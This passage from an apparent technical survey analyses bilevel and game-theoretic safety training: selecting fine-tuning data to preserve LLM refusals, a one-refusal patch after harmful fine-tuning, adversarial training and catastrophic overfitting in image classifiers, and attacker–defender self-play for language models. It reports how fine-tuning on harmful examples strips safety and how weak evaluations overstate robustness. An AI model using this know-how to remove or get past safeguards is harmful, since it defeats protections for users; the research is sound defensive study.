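| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
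| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

SEAL beat random selection by 8.5 points on Llama and 9.7 on Merlinite, averaged over the three tests. On the smaller Pythia-2.8B it did better on two tests but slightly worse on HEx-PHI (54.5 against 55.5). These win rates are relative, so they don't measure how often the models complied with a harmful request.

This test is unusually favorable to the method. Harmless examples make up 80.4% of the mixture, almost exactly the share the selector keeps, and both they and the safe set come from SlimOrca. A selector could therefore do well by detecting SlimOrca's style without detecting harm. The published examples of bottom-ranked data include advice on training a dog to attack people, but also a harmless sentence about a university association's headquarters in Brussels.

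Some of the gain also comes from training on less data. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the candidate examples for Merlinite, SEAL raised the average safety win rate by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on the model used to train the selector. Keeping a random 20% raised it by 15.2 points, though SEAL did slightly better on ordinary instructions. *DataShield* (2026), which compares its method with SEAL, includes a baseline to check whether safety gains come only from using fewer examples.

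Selection also takes a lot of compute. On four A6000 GPUs, training the selector with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini took 20 hours, and fine-tuning Merlinite on the selected 80% of the data took another 13, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on the full dataset. But the selector needs training only once per dataset, and using a smaller model cuts its training time to 14 hours.

### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

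For a fixed model, the memory-saving objective is linear in the weights, so its exact minimum puts all the weight on the candidate with the lowest loss. As the weights approach this minimum, the other candidates' updates shrink, because each update is proportional to the candidate's own weight. The ranking of those candidates then stops improving, which is a problem for a method that has to rank the top 80%.

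Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, measured this collapse and added a term to prevent it. Let pⱼ be candidate j's share of the total weight. Their method, S-BDS, adds

λ Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

to the leader's objective. The sum is lowest when all shares are equal. On SEAL's own data, the top 5% of candidates held 42% of SEAL's weight but 13% of the weight with λ = 1. The effective sample size, 1/Σpⱼ², rose from 21% to 78% of the number of candidates.

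With this term, the exact minimum for a fixed model gives each candidate a share proportional to e^(−γℓⱼ/λ). This makes the shares more even, but candidates with lower loss still get larger ones. The regularizer can therefore make the ranking easier to learn, but it can't make loss a better measure of harm. The learned weights don't match this formula, evidently because the selector ended some way from its optimum. In the medical experiment, γ never exceeded 0.06. If the average loss was 3, the top 5% of candidates could hold at most 6% of the weight at the optimum, but they held 9%.

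That experiment started from 100,000 real patient questions with doctors' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the answers as relatively safe. The model rewrote 45,000 answers, and five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these over three rounds to form the safe set. The other 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 high-risk originals became the candidates, and each selection method kept 80% of them. The remaining 50,000 examples stayed unscreened for a later test.

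The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 466 patient questions and a score for answer quality on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The LESS method picks candidates whose gradients resemble those of the safe set.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers | Health score | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 57.3 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 |
| Random 80% | 62.9 | 14.6 | 81.8 | 31.2 |
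| DSIR | 62.7 | 17.0 | 81.3 | 32.4 |
| LESS | 63.1 | 16.5 | 82.0 | 31.3 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 31.3 |
| S-BDS | 69.3 | 19.0 | 85.6 | 31.8 |

S-BDS had the highest safe rate on both models. It gave about 22 more safe answers than SEAL on Llama and 14 more on Qwen, but the experiments used a single random seed, so chance could explain much of the lead. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample of 480. A complete run, including the final fine-tuning, took 7.3 GPU-hours for Llama and 8.4 for Qwen on one RTX 5090.

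As in SEAL's test, each method keeps the same share of candidates as were cleaned up, here exactly 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the safe set and the cleaned-up candidates, so a selector could succeed by recognizing that model's writing.

### The co-trained model and the model trained later

The model θ that helps choose the weights trains on the safe set throughout, which pushes it toward safety, but a user who later fine-tunes a model on the selected data does not use the safe set. The penalty corrects for this difference only if γ/(1 − γ) is large. In SEAL's Llama run, γ was 0, 0.03 and 0.06 in the three passes through the data, and in its Merlinite run it never exceeded 0.02.

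Suppose a single number measures how safe a model is, and the safe set pulls it toward 1 as strongly as the selected data pulls it toward −1. At γ = 0.06, the co-trained model settles at 0.88. A model that then trains on the selected data alone ends at −1.

The real imbalance may be even larger. SEAL's weights sum to 1, so with 112,000 candidates the average weight is about 0.000009. Step 3 multiplies each candidate's gradient by its weight as well as by γ, so unless the code rescales the weights, the co-trained model hardly learns from the candidates. Shi and colleagues rescale the weights to average 1 but use the same small values of γ.

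With such a small γ, the selector mostly picks candidates that a model trained on safe data already predicts well. The goal of the bilevel problem is to pick candidates that leave a model safe after it trains on them. These can be different candidates, since a harmless-looking example can be easy to predict and still weaken refusals.

SEAL's evaluation would expose the difference, because it scores a fresh model trained on the selected data. In the Merlinite test, the difference can't be hidden, because the selector was trained using Phi-3-mini and a different model was then trained on the selection. Shi and colleagues also restart the final training from the original safety-trained model. The gains in both tables are therefore for the model a user would get, whatever the quality of the bilevel solution. Neither study reports the co-trained model's safety scores, so the size of the difference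 is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that models end up safer when training includes safety examples along with the selected data. Adding a few safety examples to SEAL's selection raised its win rate on HEx-PHI by 8 points on Llama and 3 on Merlinite. In the medical study, training on the selected data alone gave Llama a safe rate of 69.3%, and putting the 25,000 safe examples back raised it to 74.7%. For Qwen, the rate rose only from 85.6% to 86.3%. The medical comparison is rough because the training budgets may differ between runs.

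Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe no such retraining in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, and their results appear to come from the co-trained model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 56,000 samples, using SEAL's mixture as the candidate data. Their offline method selects from fixed data, much as SEAL does. Their online method has the model write new answers to some of the questions during training, which replaces bad answers without discarding the questions.

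| Method | Loss on safe data | Loss on selected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates only | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| Equal mix of safe data and candidates | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| Random selection | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| LESS | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| DSIR | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Offline selection | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Online, rewriting the lowest-ranked 10% | 0.82 | 1.02 |

The offline method's lower safe loss is only weak evidence that data selection helps, because its objective gave the safe data 90%, 80% and 70% of the weight in the three passes, while the equal mix gave them 50%. A fairer baseline would mix in unselected candidates, using the same proportions as the offline method in each pass.

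The second column is also hard to interpret as a safety result. If the scored candidates include the rewritten answers, their loss falls partly because a model assigns high probability to its own text. If the candidates are the original unsafe answers, a lower loss means the model has become more likely to give them. The safety experiment also measured accuracy on general question-answering tests, but not responses to harmful requests.

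Xiao and colleagues prove that a model at the exact solution of their offline problem does as well on the safe set as any model can. The proof uses the optimistic convention and assumes that some model fits all the candidates perfectly and that at least one candidate is compatible with the best safe-set performance. Putting all the weight on one compatible example would satisfy the theorem, because some safe model fits that example. But a user who trains on that example alone could get any model that fits it, including an unsafe one.

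Rewriting answers adds relatively little compute. On a different dataset, a Llama run on an H100 took 10.5 hours with an equal mix, 11.8 with offline selection and 13.8 with one new answer for each of 10% of the questions. However, five new answers per question raised the time to 30.5 hours.

### A single example after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues avoid the gap by reversing the order. The user fine-tunes first, and the provider then trains the result on one refusal. The leader picks this refusal, w, from 256 candidates to minimize

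E_harm KL(π₀‖π_w) + E_task KL(π_ft‖π_w),

where π₀ is the original model, π_ft is the user's fine-tuned model and π_w is that model after the patch. The first term keeps the patched model close to the original on harmful prompts, and the second keeps it close to the user's model on the user's task. The selected example refuses to explain how to bypass system security checks. In the table below, each user had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

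| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (10 examples, the API's minimum) | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The patch hardly changed task performance. When users mixed 100 harmful examples into training on database queries, it lowered Llama-3.1's score from 97.3 to 97.1 and left Mistral's and Qwen's unchanged. On Llama-2 fine-tuned on database queries alone, the patch reduced attack success from 15.4% to zero and took 0.02 extra GPU-hours. STAR-DSS, the only competing defence that also reached zero, took 2.45 extra GPU-hours.

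The scored model is the one the provider would deploy, so these results don't depend on how well the selection algorithm solves its bilevel problem. The approximation is hardly necessary at this scale, since trying all 256 candidates at 0.02 GPU-hours each would take about 5 GPU-hours, plus evaluation time. The choice of candidate does matter somewhat. On Llama-2, a refusal about malware left attack success at 16.4%, while three general refusals left it at 0.3% or less.

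### Unlisted harms and uncooperative users

All of these methods need someone to supply suitable safe data. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), which uses SEAL as a baseline for role-play fine-tuning, notes that SEAL strictly requires external safety data. If the safe set omits a kind of harm, the leader's objective does not directly favor rejecting candidate examples that teach it. Protection may still extend to that harm, as the success of a single general refusal suggests, but these experiments provide little evidence of how far. The medical test covers the same five risk categories that guided the rewriting of its safe set, and it uses only English questions with single answers.

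Data selection has also done little so far to keep harmless data from weakening safety. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on benign instructions only, SEAL's average win rate on the two safety tests was 52.3%, compared with 51.8% for random selection. On HEx-PHI, random selection did slightly better.

A user who controls the training can also ignore the selection. In the medical study, Llama's safe rate was 38.0% after training on the 50,000 unscreened examples, 55.6% when half the training examples came from the combined safe and selected data, and 74.7% when all of them did. Shen and colleagues have in mind a company that fine-tunes its own closed model on customers' data and can therefore enforce the selection. The one-example patch suits the same setting, because the provider must apply it after the user's training. It worked even when a malicious user had trained the model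 to give a harmful answer to the question in the patch. Someone who holds the model's weights can skip either step or train the safeguards away afterwards.

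## Image-classifier experiments on training against worst-case inputs

Researchers rarely know how far a language-model follower was from its optimum, because solving its problem much better would take too much compute. This gap is easier to study in image classifiers. Unlike an attacker who writes prompts, an attacker who alters pixels has a fixed limit on the size of the change and a gradient to follow, so researchers can attack a trained classifier again with a much stronger method. In such tests, some classifiers that were over 90% accurate against the attack used in training were almost never right against a stronger one.

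### The minimax problem

In adversarial training, the leader chooses a classifier's weights θ. For each training image x with label y, the follower chooses a change δ to the pixels:

minimize over θ the average over images of max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

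The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every pixel value up or down by a small amount, whichever raises the loss, and then clips the result to the limits. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step. For final tests, most researchers use AutoAttack, a suite that runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail.

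Single-step training is attractive because it is fast. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with PGD, which took 6,954 seconds, and with single-step FGSM, which took 1,996 seconds.

### Danskin's theorem

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image and δ* for the change that causes it. The hypergradient has the usual two terms:

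∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ ℓ.

By Danskin's theorem, the second term disappears if ℓ and its gradient in θ are continuous, the permitted changes form a closed and bounded set, and δ* is the only maximizer. The leader can then find the worst change, treat it as a constant and differentiate as in ordinary training.

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the optimality conditions that explain this. If a pixel's change is strictly inside its limits, the slope of the loss there is zero, since otherwise the attacker could increase the loss further. If the change is at a limit and the slope is nonzero, it stays at that limit when θ changes slightly. One of the two factors is therefore zero for each pixel.

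Suppose ℓ = θδ − ½δ² with |δ| ≤ 1. At θ = 0.6, the worst change is δ = 0.6, and the correct gradient is also 0.6. An attack that gets only halfway stops at δ = θ/2 = 0.3. If the leader treats this δ as a constant, it computes a gradient of 0.3. Including the attack's response to θ adds ½ × 0.3 = 0.15, for a total of 0.45. The weak attack therefore makes the first term too small and the second term nonzero, and including the second term corrects only half of the error.

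The second term also vanishes at a local maximum, so a vanishing term doesn't show that the attack has found the worst case.

### Single-step training as a linearized follower

FGSM approximates the loss around an image as a linear function of the pixels. If g is the gradient of the loss and each pixel can change by at most ε, this approximation is highest at the perturbation δ = ε · sign(g), which is the FGSM step. FGSM therefore finds the worst-case perturbation if the loss is linear over the whole permitted range.

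Zhang and colleagues show that the popular variant Fast-AT, which starts from a random point z, exactly solves

minimize −(δ − z)ᵀ sign(g) + (1/2α)‖δ − z‖² over the permitted δ,

where g is the slope at z and α is the step size. The derivative of the sign function is zero except where it jumps. Treating the attack as a constant therefore gives the right gradient for the loss under this one-step attack at almost every θ. As with early stopping, the leader follows an exact gradient of the wrong objective.

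The leader can improve that objective by bending the loss so that the one-step attack fails, even though inputs with higher loss remain within reach. For example, suppose the loss at distance t along the attack direction is t(8 − t)/4. Its slope at the start is 2, so the tangent predicts a loss of 16 at t = 8. The actual loss there is 0, but the loss reaches its maximum of 4 at t = 4.

### Catastrophic overfitting

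Networks do learn to bend the loss this way. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports results for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained against FGSM on CIFAR-10. The final model classified 75.43% of unaltered test images correctly, 94.22% under FGSM, 1.49% under PGD-10, and none under APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so accuracy under a worst-case attack can't exceed 75.43%, and the higher score under FGSM means that FGSM wasn't finding the worst case.

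This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed model with steps of different sizes. The model had been trained against steps of 8/255 and still did well at 6/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255, even though smaller steps should be easier to resist.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks the collapse during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network stayed robust to the training attack. In a repeat run with frequent checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A weak three-step attack did not reveal the collapse, as accuracy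 under it rose to 86%.

Pan also averaged the network's weights over recent training steps. The averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from its weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore barely pushes gradient descent back toward the robust weights.

Researchers don't agree on the cause of the collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, blame the combination of one large attack step with alternating updates of leader and follower. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network overfits to a trigger pattern. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features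 in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network forgets features that several classes share. These accounts may be compatible, since they describe different aspects of the collapse.

### Detecting the collapse

Occasionally running a stronger attack can detect most collapses. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, and plain FGSM training selected this way reached 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their best PGD-trained network reached 50.5%, so the FGSM result is much lower, but it is still far above zero.

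Teymourian and colleagues propose using the cosine between the loss gradients at the start and end of the attack step as a warning sign, which takes almost no extra computation. In their example, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

Pan's remedy resets the network to its averaged weights when PGD-10 accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value. It builds on a training method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs of that method collapsed without the resets and none did with them, though four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate with resets. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.9%.

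Some failed networks also pass the stronger check. Pan reports a collapsed run whose PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images stayed high. Pan and Yao's results for ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, suggest another. Over three runs, its accuracy averaged 50.7% under PGD-10 (standard deviation 3.5 points) and 32.5% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.3 points). These figures fit two normal runs and one that scored about 47% under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. A team with only the PGD-10 score would have had little reason to reject that third network.

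Weak tests can also distort comparisons between methods. Wang and colleagues reused attacks from earlier epochs to keep the follower from collapsing, and reported 56.3% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10, 3.1 points above PGD training. Pan and Yao tested this method with somewhat different training settings. It tied with the best PGD-trained network under PGD-10, at 55.0%, but was 2 points worse under AutoAttack. It fell further behind on harder data, with 20.0% against 26.9% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 11.2% against 19.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

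### Fast-BAT and the missing term

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Fast-BAT, restores the implicit term. It replaces sign(g) with g itself in the linearized problem, so that the attack responds smoothly to θ. The attack is then

δ* = clip(z + g/λ),

where 1/λ is the step size. To differentiate it, they assume that the loss has no curvature in the pixels, which is roughly true for ReLU networks. The implicit term then involves only pixels strictly inside their limits, since clipped pixels don't respond to θ. If the attacker maximizes the training loss, the term is the gradient of

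(1/2λ) Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂δᵢ)²,

summed over those pixels. Restoring it therefore penalizes steep slopes that the attack has not yet exploited.

The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs with an 18-layer network. For each network, the limit was the same in training and testing. Gradient alignment is an earlier remedy that penalizes changes in the gradient's direction near an image.

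| Training method | Clean, limit 8/255 | AutoAttack, limit 8/255 | Clean, limit 16/255 | AutoAttack, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.4 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 12.5 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.7 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 18.0 |
| Two-step PGD | 82.0 | 41.7 | 68.0 | 15.4 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 18.8 |

Fast-BAT had the highest robust accuracy at both limits. It also avoided the sharp drop that Fast-AT had at limits above 8/255 when training ran to the end. It took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 23 for Fast-AT. Including the curvature raised PGD accuracy by only 0.3 points at the smaller limit and increased the time to 83 seconds.

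It is less clear that the implicit term produced these gains. The chain rule gives the term a weight of 1/λ, or about 20 at the smaller limit, but the published settings use 0.1, about 0.5% of that. Fast-BAT also takes a preliminary attack step before it linearizes the loss, so its attacker is stronger than Fast-AT's. Two-step PGD is therefore a fairer baseline, and Fast-BAT beats it by about 3.5 points at both limits. But the implicit term is not the only difference between these two methods, since Fast-BAT's attack does not use the sign of the gradient.

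These 2022 results are now mainly of historical interest. Several single-step methods in Pan and Yao's comparison reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller limit with a network of similar size, although they train for 100 epochs instead of 20. That comparison does not include Fast-BAT.

### An attacker with the wrong objective

Robey and colleagues identified a flaw that would remain even if the attacker solved its problem exactly. The defender wants few misclassifications, but training uses cross-entropy because the number of errors has no useful gradient. Minimizing cross-entropy works for the defender, who is the leader, because every misclassification has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69, and a low enough loss therefore rules out errors. Maximizing it doesn't work for the attacker, who is the follower, because an input can have a high loss and still be classified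 correctly.

Their first example compares two possible outputs of a classifier with K classes, where the first class is correct and e is a small positive number:

- A = (1/K + e, 1/K − e, 1/K, …, 1/K)
- B = (½ − e, ½ + e, 0, …, 0)

A is still correct because the first class has the highest probability, but B is an error. With K = 10 and e = 0.01, the cross-entropy is −log 0.11 = 2.21 for A and −log 0.49 = 0.71 for B. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore chooses A and misses the error. As K grows and e shrinks, the loss of A grows without limit and the loss of B approaches 0.69.

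A second example shows that this can happen with an actual classifier. The classifier takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and picks whichever of three classes has the highest score, where the scores are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the point (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), so it correctly picks the first class. The attacker may move the point by up to 0.8 in any direction. Within that range, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still correct. At (0.57, −0.43) the cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the scores are (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly picks the third class.

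The usual relaxation can still guarantee some robustness if someone can compute the exact worst-case cross-entropy, contrary to Robey and colleagues' conclusion that it voids all guarantees. Every error has a loss of at least log 2, so the worst-case error rate is at most the average worst-case loss divided by log 2. An average of 0.07 would guarantee an error rate of at most about 10%. In the second example, the worst-case loss of 0.97 is above log 2, so the bound correctly allows for an error. The examples do show that a classifier can answer correctly at the points of highest loss without being robust. In practice, the relaxation gives no guarantee, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

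One remedy gives the defender and the attacker different objectives. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, but the attacker maximizes the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin is an error, so an attacker who finds the largest margin finds an error whenever one exists. The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin.

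With different objectives, the problem is no longer minimax, so Danskin's theorem doesn't apply and the implicit term generally isn't zero. The training algorithm appears to drop the term anyway by treating the attack as a constant. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. Each cell gives the result for the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and then for the last checkpoint.

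| Trained against | Clean | PGD-10 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0 / 75.4 | 42.6 / 1.5 | 41.6 / 0.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 46.7 / 39.9 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.7 / 45.4 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 50.0 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

With ten steps, BETA's best checkpoint was no more robust than PGD's, but the BETA-trained network was more robust at the end of training. The PGD-trained network gradually lost robustness after its peak, a milder problem called robust overfitting, while the BETA-trained network hardly changed. Robey and colleagues attribute this difference to the corrected objective, but their theory doesn't predict that the loss would occur late in training.

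BETA can also be used to test trained models. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. However, AutoAttack already included a targeted attack that searches one wrong class at a time, and this attack alone matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine models. BETA's main drawback is that it runs a separate search for each wrong class, so it needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would need 999 on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

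### Defences that hid their gradients

An attack can also fail because the classifier has no useful gradient. If a defence rounds every pixel value before classifying the image, the output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. It may still be easy to make the classifier mislabel the image with a change that crosses a rounding threshold.

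Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 warning by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that defences with hidden gradients can look more robust than they are. One symptom is that attacks built on a different network work better than attacks that use the defended network's own gradients. Fast-BAT passed this check, with 78–80% accuracy under attacks built on other networks and 48.7% under direct PGD. Pan found hidden gradients in collapsed FGSM-trained networks, so training can produce them even when nobody intended it.

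AutoAttack, published in 2020, made such mistakes less common. It needs no tuning by the defender, and one of its four attacks uses no gradients. *RobustBench*, which introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, notes that in almost every case AutoAttack had fooled the classifier on more images than the evaluation in the original publication. It also invites attacks adapted to individual defences, in case new defences overfit to AutoAttack.

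MeanSparse, a 2024 method, shows why this is still necessary. It adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists it at 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the original network. An adapted attack, which replaces the operation's derivative with a smoother approximation, cut this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records a similar fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, again just below the original network. The apparent gains therefore came at least partly from a weaker attack, and no evidence remains that the operation helps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

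### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a 2024 network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Known attacks therefore make it misclassify about another 20% of the test images. The best CIFAR-100 entry reaches 42.66% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Bunzel reports a mean of 46.7% over 30 robust models, with a stricter limit of 4/255 on the attacker.

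This robustness lowers ordinary accuracy. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary classifier, and the gap is 13.1 points on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design.

Leaderboard scores also depend on resources as well as training methods. The top CIFAR-10 network used 300 million synthetic images. Pan and Yao warn that synthetic data on this scale may weaken the separation between training and test images and inflate robustness scores. In their own comparison, which uses small networks of the same design and no extra data, PGD training with averaged weights reaches 50.5%. LIET, a single-step method that Pan helped develop, reaches 50.0% in less than 40% of the time. Pan's later method with resets reaches 50.5%. Single-step training can therefore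 come close to multi-step training under AutoAttack.

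## Language-model experiments with an attacker and a defender trained together

Unlike a pixel attack on an image classifier, an attack on a language model can be any text, and gradients are a poor guide to which words to change. Several teams therefore treat red-teaming as a game in which one language model learns to write attacks while another learns to resist them. Two of these teams have proved that the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches an exact equilibrium. In experiments, the trained defenders resist far more attacks than the original models did, but many held-out attacks still succeed.

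### Who moves first

Within a conversation, the attacker is the leader and the defender is the follower, because the defender reads the attacker's prompt before answering. When a model is released, the order is reversed. The developer first commits to a set of weights, and attackers can then study the model for as long as they like. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that published defences often failed once attackers adapted to them.

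Let r(x, y) be the defender's reward for answering prompt x with y, and let π be a rule that gives an answer to every prompt. If the defender can choose any rule at all, the order makes no difference:

max over π of [min over x of r(x, π(x))] = min over x of [max over y of r(x, y)].

The left side is the release order and the right side is the conversation order. The two sides are equal because the defender can put its best answer to every prompt into the rule in advance.

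A real model can't follow every possible rule for answering prompts, because all its answers come from the same weights. Suppose training can make a model safe on prompt A or on prompt B, but not on both. If the developer retrains it after each attack, it is always safe on the latest prompt. Once the developer releases it, an attacker can send the other prompt. Tests against only the most recent attacker would miss this weakness.

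### A safety theorem for Nash equilibrium

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a safety theorem for its June 2025 method, Self-RedTeam. A reward model scores each exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer gets −1, a safe answer gets at least 0, and a plain refusal gets 0. The defender maximizes the average score and the attacker minimizes it. According to the theorem, if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe.

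The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could raise the score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

The argument holds only if the reward is zero-sum, a refusal never scores below 0, and the equilibrium is exact. It also defines "safe" by the reward model's output.

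The theorem also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the theorem guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0, as Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC*. Suppose refusal is the only safe answer to prompt A, while prompt B also has a helpful safe answer that scores 1. The attacker always sends A and the defender always refuses, so the score is 0. If the defender would answer B helpfully half the time and harmfully half the time, B's average score is also 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to B, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though half of the answers to B would be harmful.

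The game that Liu and colleagues implemented also rewards both players for correct formatting, and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites. They treat these extra rewards as constraints on the players and state that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything and an attacker that only ever sends one harmful prompt. The constraints exclude both, because they forbid the defender to refuse harmless queries and require the attacker to remain able to produce harmless prompts. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the rest safely could repair the defender's half of the proof, but producing such a defender is much of the purpose of the training.

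### Prompts that the attacker never sends

Wen and colleagues exclude the example with prompts A and B by using a stricter equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has a safe fallback answer, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0, and that a best answer exists. Under these assumptions, every answer the defender gives with positive probability has a reward of at least 0.

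The proof relies on the fallback, which ensures that the best answer to any prompt scores at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a worse answer, it could raise its average score by always giving the best one.

This proof does not involve the attacker. It shows only that a defender who responds optimally to every prompt is safe, provided that a safe answer exists and the reward ranks it above the unsafe ones. The attacker matters in training because it finds the prompts on which the defender does not yet respond optimally. The conclusion is also too strong for an ordinary language model, which gives every possible answer, including unsafe ones, a nonzero probability.

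### An attacker with its own objective

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, drop the zero-sum assumption. They argue that it makes the attacker's task too easy, because an attacker can lower the defender's reward by getting it to produce gibberish, which reveals little about safety. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to get the defender to comply if the original request was harmful and to deflect if it was harmless.

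The game is then no longer minimax, as with Robey and colleagues' remedy for image classifiers, so even a perfect attacker may miss the prompts that are worst for the defender.

Each player's objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from its original model. Paulus and colleagues show that the resulting game has a unique equilibrium, but that equilibrium need not be completely safe. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some attack prompt 90% of the time, and a safe answer earns 1 more unit of reward than a harmful one. With the KL weight they used, β = 0.1, the closed form for a KL-penalized policy gives a harmful share of 0.04%. An attacker who sent the prompt 10,000 times would still have about a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

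Their uniqueness argument also lets the defender's answer depend on the original request, which a real defender never sees. If a harmful request and a harmless one can both lead to the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often the attacker starts from each. The defender's problem then depends on the attacker's strategy, but the argument assumes it doesn't.

### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

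Training never reaches an exact equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, let a be the most the attacker could gain by changing its strategy alone, and let d be the most the defender could gain. Since the defender could always refuse, the current average score is at least −d. Since the attacker could always send any single prompt, no prompt's average score is more than a below the current one. The average score on every prompt is therefore at least

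−(a + d).

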